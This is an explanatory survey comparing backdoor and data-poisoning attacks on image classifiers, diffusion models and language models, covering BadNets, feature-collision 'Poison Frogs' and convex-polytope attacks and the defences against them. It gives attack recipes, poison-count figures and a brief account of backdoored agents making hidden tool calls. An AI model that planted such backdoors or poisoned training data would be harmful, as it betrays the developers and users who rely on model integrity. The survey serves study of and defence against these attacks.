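# Backdoor attacks on neural networks compared with clean-label and prompt-triggered poisoning of generative models

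## Training-time attacks and how to compare them

A training-time attack corrupts a machine-learning model before anyone uses it. The attacker tampers with the model's training data, code or stored parameters, and the corruption remains when the model is deployed. The most studied form is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training samples to make the trained model misbehave. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017 researchers planted hidden behaviours in image classifiers, and later work extended poisoning to systems that generate pictures and text.

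Published attacks are hard to compare because some papers assume an attacker who trains the model, while others assume a stranger who posts pictures online. Papers also measure the amount of poison in different units.

### How the models learn

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its training set pairs every picture with a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign". During training, the model predicts a label, a loss function measures the error, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce it. Most of the network converts pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, and only the last layer turns features into a class. Two pictures can look nothing alike to a person and still have nearly the same features, and several of the subtler attacks exploit this.

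A text-to-image diffusion model learns from images paired with captions, which it uses in place of class labels. A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts each caption into numbers. During training, the program adds random noise to the image, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy image and the encoded caption. The denoising loss is the squared difference between the added and predicted noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Latent diffusion, the common variant, adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image to save computation.

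*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which describes a well-known poisoning attack on image generators, puts the training sets of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at 500 million to 5 billion images scraped from the web. These images undergo little moderation beyond an automated check that each caption matches its image.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, it learns from a huge body of mostly public text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, to turn the raw predictor into an assistant. Developers also use continued training, which updates a finished model on fresh data. Image models go through the same stages. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of about 600,000 dollars for training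 the first version of Stable Diffusion from scratch. Developers made versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 by continuing to train earlier versions.

The training stage determines who can insert poisoned samples and how much clean data those samples are mixed with. Anyone can post to the web pages used for pretraining. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the feasibility of this second route is less well studied.

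### How a poisoned sample looks, and when the harm appears

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains the attacker's trigger. The trigger is a pattern, string or phrase, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd sequence of characters in a text. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues treat backdoor poisoning as a subclass of data poisoning, which is right for backdoors planted through training data, but an attacker can also put a backdoor into a finished model.

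"Dirty-label" and "clean-label" describe how a poisoned sample looks to a person. A dirty-label sample has a label or caption that is visibly wrong for its content, such as a photograph of a cat captioned "a dog in the snow". A clean-label sample looks correctly labelled or captioned. The terms indicate whether someone inspecting the training set would notice anything, but not which inputs will later set off the harm.

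Two examples show that whether a poison uses wrong labels and whether it creates a backdoor are separate questions. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow square on photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. This dirty-label poison creates a backdoor, so the trained model classifies stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs but still recognizes other stop signs. In the second example, the attacker alters photographs of dogs very slightly, so that their features resemble those of one particular fish photograph, and keeps the label "dog". After training, the model classifies that one fish as a dog. This poison is clean-label and creates no backdoor, because the attacker doesn't add anything to the fish photograph.

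An attack can be both a backdoor and clean-label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a method by Turner and others that starts from correctly labelled pictures of the target class, such as dogs. The attacker distorts the pictures a little to make them harder to learn, then adds the trigger. Every poisoned picture still shows a dog and is labelled "dog". Because the dog is harder to recognise, the model learns to rely on the trigger, and it later classifies almost any picture containing the trigger as a dog.

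The term "clean-label" is not used uniformly. NIST defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the samples but not their labels. That definition suits a classifier whose owner does the labelling. It fits scraped image-caption pairs badly, because the person who uploads a picture usually writes the caption too, and may write a truthful one. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on attacking image generators, classifies Nightshade as clean-label because its images and text still agree, although Shan and colleagues, who developed Nightshade, assume an attacker who can edit both. For generative models, judging samples by their appearance is more useful, but people can still disagree about how clean a sample is. Goldblum and colleagues complain that many supposedly clean-label attacks change images enough to leave them visibly corrupted.

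### Two meanings of "prompt-triggered"

In generative models, text in the prompt activates the poison's effect, and authors use "trigger" loosely for two quite different setups.

In one training-time attack, the attacker plants a rare string in the training data. Souly and colleagues trained language models on documents in which such a string precedes random gibberish, and the finished models produce gibberish after the string and normal text otherwise. This is a backdoor in the strict sense because users who never type the string never see the effect.

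In the other arrangement, the word is ordinary. Shan and colleagues describe a model that draws cats whenever the prompt contains "dog", so that "a large dog driving a car" produces a cat driving a car. They call this prompt-specific poisoning and stress that it works on everyday prompts with "no triggers necessary". The attack affects every user who asks for a dog, and the attacker need not be present.

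"Prompt-triggered poisoning" can cover both backdoors and targeted poisoning, as long as the two are still distinguished. They are easy to confuse. NIST puts them in separate categories, yet one of its examples of targeted poisoning is a model that gives degenerate answers to queries containing "a particular trigger word or phrase". A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would type the word anyway. If they would, the developer has a good chance of noticing the fault soon after release, and the attacker has to overcome everything the model learns about that word from clean data. With a made-up string, the attacker has no such learning to overcome.

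### What the attacker has to control

NIST lists an attacker's capabilities one by one, and four of them form a rough ladder.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Training inputs, while someone else assigns the labels | Files sent to a malware-scanning service, which labels them itself |
| Samples and labels | Training inputs together with their labels or captions | A captioned picture on a public web page |
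| Training procedure | The training code, the loss or the generation process | A cloud company that trains models for clients |
| Finished weights | The parameters of a trained model | A doctored model on a public hosting site |

Control over samples, with or without their labels, amounts to data-only access. Control over the training procedure or the weights is pipeline access.

The ladder is rough because an attacker with a higher level of access does not always have the levels below it. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker alters only the text encoder of an image generator and has no access to the encoder's original training data. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an earlier method, EvilEdit, that edits a diffusion model's weights directly and needs neither training nor data. Such an attack uses no poisoned samples, so comparing it with a data-poisoning attack by sample count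 makes no sense.

A backdoor attack does not necessarily require access to the training pipeline. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls a small part of the training data for ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model with extra inputs such as outlines. The attacker takes no part in the training and does not know the architecture. Each poisoned pair combines a marked input with an image the attacker chose, and ordinary training on these pairs implants the backdoor.

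A paper may also assume more access than its attack needs. Goldblum and colleagues give an example from 2017. In BadNets, whoever trains the model plants the backdoor, but that same year Chen and others got the same basic method to work without access to training and with significantly fewer poisoned examples.

Access also affects how much of the training data an attacker can poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider must keep the poisoning rate low, typically at 5% or less, to avoid alerting the model's builder. A malicious builder doesn't need to avoid detection during training and can poison the whole training set. A high rate in a paper about such a builder may therefore reflect convenience, and is weak evidence of the lowest rate that would have worked.

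Knowledge of the model is a separate requirement. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights. The simplest backdoors require hardly any knowledge, because a trigger such as a yellow square doesn't depend on the details of the network. Attacks that tune an image so that its features resemble those of another image do require knowing how the victim model computes features. An attacker who can't find this out usually crafts the poison using a surrogate model, which is a different model that the attacker has access to. Shan and colleagues assume the surrogate is an open-source image generator. However, Goldblum and colleagues report a benchmark in which such feature-based attacks were brittle when the victim's architecture and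 training settings were unknown.

Finally, a backdoor is useless unless the trigger appears in an input after deployment. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. Supplying the trigger is often easy, since an attacker can put a sticker on a real road sign or type a string into a chatbot. But *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) criticises a group of attacks on diffusion models that put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts. Many succeed almost every time in the laboratory, but the attacker cannot set the noise on a victim's own machine, and the paper concludes that these attacks have little practical value. Prompt-specific poisoning avoids this problem because victims type the targeted word themselves.

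### Three ways to count poison

The simplest measure of a poisoning attack's size is the number of poisoned samples. The poisoning rate is that number divided by the size of the whole training set. A narrower measure divides it by the number of training samples about the attacked concept. This measure depends on the concept share, which is the fraction of the training set about a given concept. Shan and colleagues give a concept share of 0.1% for "dog" in a typical image-caption collection.

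Suppose a dataset has 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, 100 of which mention dogs, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs with "dog" in the caption. The absolute number of poisoned pairs is 100, and the poisoning rate is 100 out of 100,100, or about 0.1%. Among pairs that mention dogs, however, 100 out of 200 are poisoned, or 50%. A paper could accurately report either percentage for the same attack.

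The measures also behave differently as the training set grows. If the clean set grows a thousandfold, to 100 million pairs with 100,000 about dogs, and the number of poisoned pairs stays at 100, the poisoning rate falls to 0.0001% and the poison's share of the dog data to 0.1%. The attack works as well as before if success depends on the absolute number of poisoned pairs, but if it depends on their share of the dog data, the attacker needs 100,000 of them for the same effect. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker with a fixed percentage of the data, an assumption that implies the practical risk shrinks as models get bigger.

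Evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make a language-model agent issue hidden tool calls, tested this most directly. It varied the number of poisoned and clean examples independently across 161 fine-tuning runs on one small model, Qwen3-4B. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when there was so little clean data that 750 would have made up 49% of the set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with their percentage. Clean data still mattered because it kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

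NIST, by contrast, describes attacks that use no trigger and target a whole subpopulation of inputs, where the number of poisoned samples has to grow in proportion to the subpopulation. Competition from clean data probably explains the difference. Every clean picture of a dog counteracts poison aimed at "dog", but when a string occurs only in the poisoned samples, no clean sample contradicts what the model learns about it, so adding clean data does little to dilute the poison.

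### The claim of 2023

Shan and colleagues contrasted their attack with what they presented as the accepted view, that an attacker must poison a sizeable percentage of the training set. They reported that backdoors in classifiers need a poisoning rate above 5%, and that indiscriminate attacks, which aim to degrade a classifier's overall performance, need 20%. They also cited a recent backdoor attack on a diffusion model that had to poison half of the dataset. In a training set of hundreds of millions of images, even 1% would mean millions of poisoned samples, far more than an attacker without special resources could manage.

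They also wrote that earlier backdoors in diffusion models assume an attacker who can change the denoising steps or the training loss, whereas prompt-specific poisoning would require only putting poisoned samples on the web. It would need few samples, they argued, because a single concept accounts for so little of the training data.

Shan and colleagues' claim about access concerns only diffusion models; they did not say that every backdoor in a classifier requires pipeline access. Their claim about quantity depends on where the percentages come from. For the 5% figure, they cite BadNets and a 2018 attack by Liu and others, who embedded a backdoor in an already trained model. In both cases, the attacker controlled the training or the model and had little reason to use less poisoned data, so 5% could be well above the minimum needed.

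The attacks are also hard to compare because the older ones are reported as percentages of a whole dataset and the newer one as a number of samples per concept. Half of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 pairs is 500 samples, while 0.1% of a web collection of 600 million pairs is 600,000 samples.

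## BadNets: a backdoor planted by whoever trains the model

Much of the research on backdoors assumes that the attacker trains the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this case for image classifiers, and is one of the two sources for the 5% poisoning rate that Shan and colleagues gave for backdoors in classifiers. Training a large network in 2017 could take weeks on many graphics processors, so users often rented the machines or outsourced the training entirely. Two days before the deadline of that year's largest machine-learning conference, the price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon reached its maximum of $144 an hour.

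### The user's test and the attacker's two goals

Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a trainer her training set and a design for a network, which specifies the number of layers, their sizes and the function each neuron applies. The trainer returns the finished weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so she holds back some labelled images, called the validation set, and measures the model's accuracy on them. She accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a threshold a∗, which might come from her knowledge of the task, a simpler model she trained herself, or a contract with the trainer.

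In a second scenario, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to her own task through transfer learning. She keeps most of the weights and retrains only the last few layers, which takes hours instead of weeks.

The attacker wants to hand over a backdoored model B in place of the model H that honest training would have produced. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let l(x) be the class the attacker wants for x. The attacker then has two goals:

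1. The accuracy of B on the validation set is at least a∗.
2. For every input x with P(x) = 1, B(x) = l(x), and l(x) differs from H(x).

The attacker must meet the first goal without seeing the validation images. The second goal covers both targeted attacks, where l specifies a particular class, and untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts. As written, it requires success on every triggered input, but experiments measure only how often the attack succeeds.

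Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to do almost anything during training except change the architecture, which the user specified. The attacker may add samples with false labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or set weights by hand. The fixed architecture rules out the easy way to build a backdoor, which is to add a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. The original network has to do both jobs with the neurons it already has, and it wasn't obvious in 2017 that it could.

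### Handwritten digits

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues picked a random portion of the training images, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and trained a standard network on the enlarged set. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings before the network learned both to classify clean digits and to mislabel those with the trigger. An attacker with access only to the data could not have made that adjustment.

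BadNets tests all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. With a single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder variant, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor.

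The attack still worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and raised the error on clean digits. Gu and colleagues give the share of poisoned data only for this experiment in *BadNets*, and they don't claim that a smaller share would fail.

### American road signs

The second experiment used a more realistic system that finds road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted digitally onto the sign. In the targeted version, the attacker labeled stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs in the training data.

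| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues summarise the loss of clean accuracy as less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The flower model was slightly more accurate than the network without a backdoor. An untargeted version of the attack, which trained the network to give a random wrong answer whenever the yellow square appeared, lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. That network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The network without a backdoor classified 82% of the same kind of image correctly, so the stickers alone explain little of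 the failure.

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work with a physical trigger, but not how often it would work on the road.

### From American to Swedish signs

To test transfer learning, Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the American classifier and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on Swedish photographs. Because these photographs are all clean, anything left of the backdoor must come from the downloaded weights.

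The backdoor partly survived adaptation. On clean Swedish signs, the adapted model scored 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a network without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model's fell only to 70.2%.

The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop, 25%, from a strengthened attack. In the American network, the researchers found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied these neurons' input weights by 20 before the user downloaded the model. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network on such images, but clean accuracy also slipped, to 68.3%. A factor of 100 lowered triggered accuracy to 30.8% and clean accuracy to 59.4%, which a careful user would probably reject. The 25% drop therefore depends on editing the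 weights directly, which an attacker who can only submit training data cannot do.

To see whether users might download a doctored model, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained networks, which listed 39 models on a wiki. An attacker could have edited the wiki to link to a different file. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is unaltered. One well-known model had a checksum that did not match its file, and nobody mentioned the mismatch in the 24 comments under it.

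### Why validation misses the backdoor

The user's test measures only the attacker's first goal, not the second, because every validation image is clean and P(x) = 0 for all of them. In the digit experiment, no original image has a bright pixel in the trigger's corner, so a validation set a thousand times larger would still miss the backdoor. The user could paste stickers on her own test images, but she would have to guess the right one.

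Checking clean accuracy for each class might sometimes have raised suspicion. The bomb model's accuracy fell 12 points on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, but only 2.9 points on average. But a model can be weak on one class for innocent reasons, and an attacker who saw such a gap could retrain with other settings until it shrank.

Once the model is deployed, the attacker still has to get the trigger into its input, which can be a serious obstacle if the model only processes data that its owner collects in private. The trigger also has to remain recognizable when a camera captures it. Gu and colleagues scaled their digital stickers to the size of each sign but had no data on the sign's angle, so the stickers were a little unrealistic.

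### A backdoor through training samples alone

Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, 2017) dropped the assumption that the attacker does the training. Its attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor any of the existing training data, and can only add a few labelled samples. In one example, a company's doors open by face recognition, and an insider on the team that collects the photographs slips in a few of his own under the name of a colleague with more access.

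The test data consisted of around 600,000 face images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. Chen and colleagues set some images aside for making poison, so that the simulated attacker never used the training images. Clean accuracy without an attack was 97.83%.

In the narrowest form of the attack, the trigger is one particular photograph of a face. The attacker makes five copies, adds faint random noise to each, and labels them with the target person's name. These copies make up less than 0.001% of the 600,000 training samples. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the trained model always identified that photograph and new noisy versions of it as the target person. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

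This version works only for one photograph and its close variants. A trigger that anyone can use takes more samples. Chen and colleagues pasted a pair of sunglasses onto faces of various people and labeled them all with the target's name. With 57 such samples, about 0.01% of the training set, around 90% of new faces with the same glasses passed as the target. Other glasses never set off the backdoor.

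They also tried blending a pattern into the whole image. If k is the pattern and x the face, the poisoned image is αk + (1 − α)x, where a small α makes the pattern faint. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training set, where someone might inspect it, and a stronger one during the attack. With random noise as the pattern and α set to 0.2 in training and 0.5 in the attack, 115 poisoned samples gave a success rate of 97%. Success also depended heavily on the trigger. Faint purple sunglasses needed 57 samples to pass 90%, but the same number gave only 7% with large black-framed glasses. With 577 samples, all the faint glasses they tested worked more than 90% of the time.

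The poisoned samples make up a larger share of the target's images than of the whole dataset. The average person in the dataset has fewer than 500 images, so 57 poisoned samples amount to roughly a tenth of all the images labeled as the target.

The attack worked less well with real objects. The researchers photographed five volunteers from five angles, wearing a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses. To test one volunteer, the researchers poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four plus a varying number of edited images. With the sunglasses, two volunteers passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned samples, but for the others the attack still failed some of the time after 200. The reading glasses were harder still, and 80 samples were enough only to make the attack work in at least one photograph in five for every volunteer.

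The sunglasses attack also needed more poisoned samples when the network had already been trained on clean faces. When only the last layer was trained on the poisoned data, the attack needed 230 samples to reach 93%, while the single-photograph attack still needed only five.

These results show that a backdoor does not always need access to the training pipeline or a poisoning rate of several per cent. The attacker does need influence over labels, though. The samples are dirty-label, meaning their labels are wrong, so anyone who knew the target could see that the faces under the target's name belonged to other people. Blending hides the trigger from such a reviewer but does not hide the mismatch between face and name. Later work, covered in the next section, removed this weakness by keeping the labels correct.

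### Rewriting a finished model

An attacker can also start from a model that someone else trained honestly. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), assumed full access to a published network but none to its training data. They chose an internal neuron and made a trigger by tuning the pixels inside a fixed shape, such as a logo, until that neuron responded strongly. They then built artificial training images by working backwards from the network's outputs, and used them, with and without the trigger, to retrain the later layers. The attack took minutes to hours. Across five applications, including face and speech recognition, it added 2.35 percentage points of error on average, and the trigger worked about 97% of the time. An arbitrary logo hardly worked because it did not activate any neuron strongly enough.

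*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes tampering that happens even later, when the model is already running on the victim's machine. The attacker computes new values for a small set of weights and writes them into memory over the old ones, partly because sending a whole new model over the network might set off an alarm.

### Three defences and what they assume

The choice of defence depends on what the defender has. The user in *BadNets* has a suspect model and some clean images, but never sees the poisoned training set, which the trainer made and kept. A company that trained its own model on samples from an insider has the training set but doesn't know which samples are poisoned.

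Trigger reconstruction suits the first defender. In *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the defender searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that would make the model put every other image into that class. For a normal class the patch has to be large to override what the image shows, but for the backdoor's target class a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. The defender therefore treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. The patch also gives a rough picture of the trigger, which helps the defender remove the backdoor.

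The method assumes that a small trigger works on any image and that most classes are uninfected. Several attacks in this section violate one of these assumptions. In the digit attack that shifts every number up by one, the same trigger leads to ten different classes, so no single patch sends all images to one class. Chen and colleagues' five-sample attack is triggered by only one face, and their blended patterns cover the entire image. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) write in *BaDExpert* that reconstruction often fails on such whole-image triggers because the defender is searching for the wrong kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues anticipated triggers that work only on certain classes and proposed an extension for them.

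Pruning deletes the neurons that clean images rarely use and keeps the rest. It makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance, but it relies on the backdoor sitting in those rarely used neurons. *BadNets* offers some support for this. Gu and colleagues found early filters devoted to the trigger in their digit networks, and in the sign networks they found the three neuron groups that they later amplified. They also suggested inspecting parts of a network that stay inactive during validation. The best-known pruning defense, fine-pruning, dates from 2018. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a traffic-sign classifier, normal accuracy fell quickly, which suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary task shared neurons in that model. Fine-pruning also doesn't tell the defender whether a model has a backdoor.

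Spectral signatures, also from 2018, are useful to a defender who has the poisoned data. The defender discards training images whose features, as computed by the network, are statistical outliers within their class. The method assumes that the trigger leaves a distinct mark on the features and that poisoned samples are a minority within the class. It can't help the user in *BadNets*, whose own copy of the training set is clean.

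Chen and colleagues had tried a cruder filter in 2017. They removed the 5% of images whose pixels were farthest from the average image, but this caught none of the poisoned images from the two attacks they checked.

### Where the defences stand

Published success rates for defences are hard to trust. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The papers most often used two attacks from 2017, BadNets and the blended patterns of Chen and colleagues. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

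Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, spectral signatures left the backdoor working in 41% of cases at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and in 95% at a rate of 20%. Part of that rise probably reflects stronger attacks, but the filter clearly missed enough poisoned images for the backdoor to still work. Reconstruction methods, including Neural Cleanse, detected successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, a backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Abad and colleagues did not retest fine-pruning, although it was among the three methods that the reviewed papers most often used for comparison.

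Newer defences also had trouble. Xie and colleagues' method does not require guessing the trigger's shape. It retrains a copy of the suspect model on a few deliberately mislabelled images, which disrupts the copy's normal task but preserves the backdoor, and then rejects any input on which the copy and the original agree. In one of their own CIFAR-10 tests, this caught over 97% of triggered inputs with fewer than 1% false alarms. But in the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, between 67% and 99% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the poisoning rate.

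NAD, a repair method, performed best overall on CIFAR-100 but still left the trigger working about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger photographs, only a data-screening method called Meta-Sift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, yet on CIFAR-100 it cut clean accuracy to around 12%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved several of them, but a user who doesn't know which attack she faces would have trouble tuning them.

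The final report of TrojAI, a programme that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies started in 2020, is more favourable to trigger reconstruction. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models, because organisations that acquire a model often can't see its training data. In the report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but became much less effective on large networks. These findings are compatible with the failures that Abad and colleagues recorded, because even the best available method can miss triggers that don't fit its assumptions.

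TrojAI also found that models sometimes develop backdoor-like weaknesses with no attacker involved. A classifier whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. Reconstructing a trigger therefore doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues also report that no method removes a backdoor with certainty while leaving normal performance intact. They consider large language models harder still, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and searching all possible texts for it is computationally infeasible.

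## Poison Frogs and label-consistent backdoors: poisoned images with correct labels

Chen et al. labelled strangers' faces with a colleague's name in their face-recognition attack, so a reviewer who knew the colleague could have noticed the wrong labels. Such an attack is also impossible when the attacker cannot choose the labels. Malware detectors, for example, often learn from files that outside antivirus companies have labelled. Clean-label attacks avoid both problems by changing only the picture, so slightly that an honest labeller gives it the label the attacker wants.

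### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how a slightly altered photograph of a dog, still labelled "dog", can make a classifier label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The fish photograph is called the target image, and the original dog photograph is called the base image, which comes from the class that the attacker wants the trained model to assign to the target.

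The attacker alters only the dog, until its features nearly match those of the fish. Researchers call this match a feature collision.

Let f(x) be the features of picture x, meaning the numbers that reach the network's last layer. Let t be the target image and b the base image. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the fish. The second is the squared pixel distance between x and the original dog image. Increasing the constant β keeps x closer to the dog image but leaves its features further from those of the fish. Both distances can be small at once because pixel changes that people hardly notice can greatly change a network's features. Nightshade later used the same kind of perturbation on captioned images.

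A two-dimensional example shows why the attack works. Suppose the network gives each picture only two features. Ordinary fish lie around (0, 0) and ordinary dogs around (4, 0), with each coordinate within 1 of its group's centre. The last layer separates the groups with a vertical line at 2 and classifies everything to the left as a fish. The target is an unusual fish at (1, 3), and the attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that its features are (1.1, 3).

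The old line puts this poisoned dog among the fish, which contradicts its label. Retraining can correct the error by tilting the line about 27 degrees, so that it still passes through (2, 0) but now also passes through (0.5, 3). All the ordinary fish and dogs stay on their proper sides. The poisoned dog is now on the dog side, and so is the target, because it is only 0.1 away from the poisoned dog. A line between the two would fit the training data equally well, but the target isn't in that data, so its position doesn't affect where retraining puts the line.

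The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, know the other training images or have access to the model's inputs after deployment. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She can't edit that email, but she can add to the filter's training data by sending messages to people inside an organisation.

The attacker does need to know f, the function that maps an image to the network's internal features. Shafahi and colleagues consider this realistic because many developers build on the same few published networks. Each attack changes the model's answer for only one chosen input.

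### One poisoned dog, then fifty poisoned frogs

The first experiment used transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a published image network, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each. They added one poisoned picture to the training data to make the model misclassify a chosen test picture. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier clean-label method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

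The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights per class and only 1,801 training pictures to fit, so training could always find a boundary that classified every picture as labelled, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that transfer learning won't generally allow a 100% success rate. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, much as in the two-dimensional example.

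The second experiment in "Poison Frogs" retrained every layer of a smaller network (end-to-end training) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures with 5,000 in each of ten classes. The network had already learned from clean pictures, so this was still fine-tuning, not training from scratch.

With end-to-end training, a single poisoned frog did not make the network classify an airplane as a frog. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, but the earlier layers changed until the poisoned frog had frog-like features again, while the airplane kept its airplane features. A feature collision exploits a flaw in how the network computes features, and end-to-end training repairs that flaw. When the earlier layers are frozen, as in the first experiment, training can only move the boundary.

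To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned pictures per attack, each made from a different base image. They also blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into every base image before optimising it. The poisoned pictures then shared visual content with the target, so the network had more trouble separating them. With 50 poisoned dogs, the network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. With 50 poisoned frogs, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the airplanes that the clean model was least sure about.

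Fifty pictures are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 1% of one class. The attack needed all three of the optimised features, the variety of base images and the faint overlay. Fifty versions of one frog failed because the network learned to ignore the perturbation. The overlay also makes the poison less clean. Shafahi and colleagues say that people often can't recognise the overlay at 30% opacity but do notice it at 50%.

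### Poison for an unknown model

Different networks compute different features, so a collision built for one may not exist in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who cannot access the victim's model or its outputs, but can collect similar training data and train surrogate models on it. Making the features collide in many surrogates at once often left visible traces of the target in the poisoned pictures, such as the tail of a fish on a picture of a hook, and the attack still transferred poorly.

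Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with poisoned images so that none of them has to match it exactly. Suppose two poisoned pictures have features (0, 2) and (2, 0) and the target has (1, 1), halfway between them. Any straight line that leaves both poisoned pictures on the "ship" side must also leave the midpoint there. In general, the attacker looks for poisoned images x₁ to xₖ such that

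f(t) = c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ), where no c is negative and they add up to 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the target's features lie within the convex hull of the poisoned images' features if and only if every linear classifier that assigns all the poisoned images to one class also assigns the target to it. The target's features will shift in an unfamiliar network, but the attack can still work if they land anywhere inside the hull.

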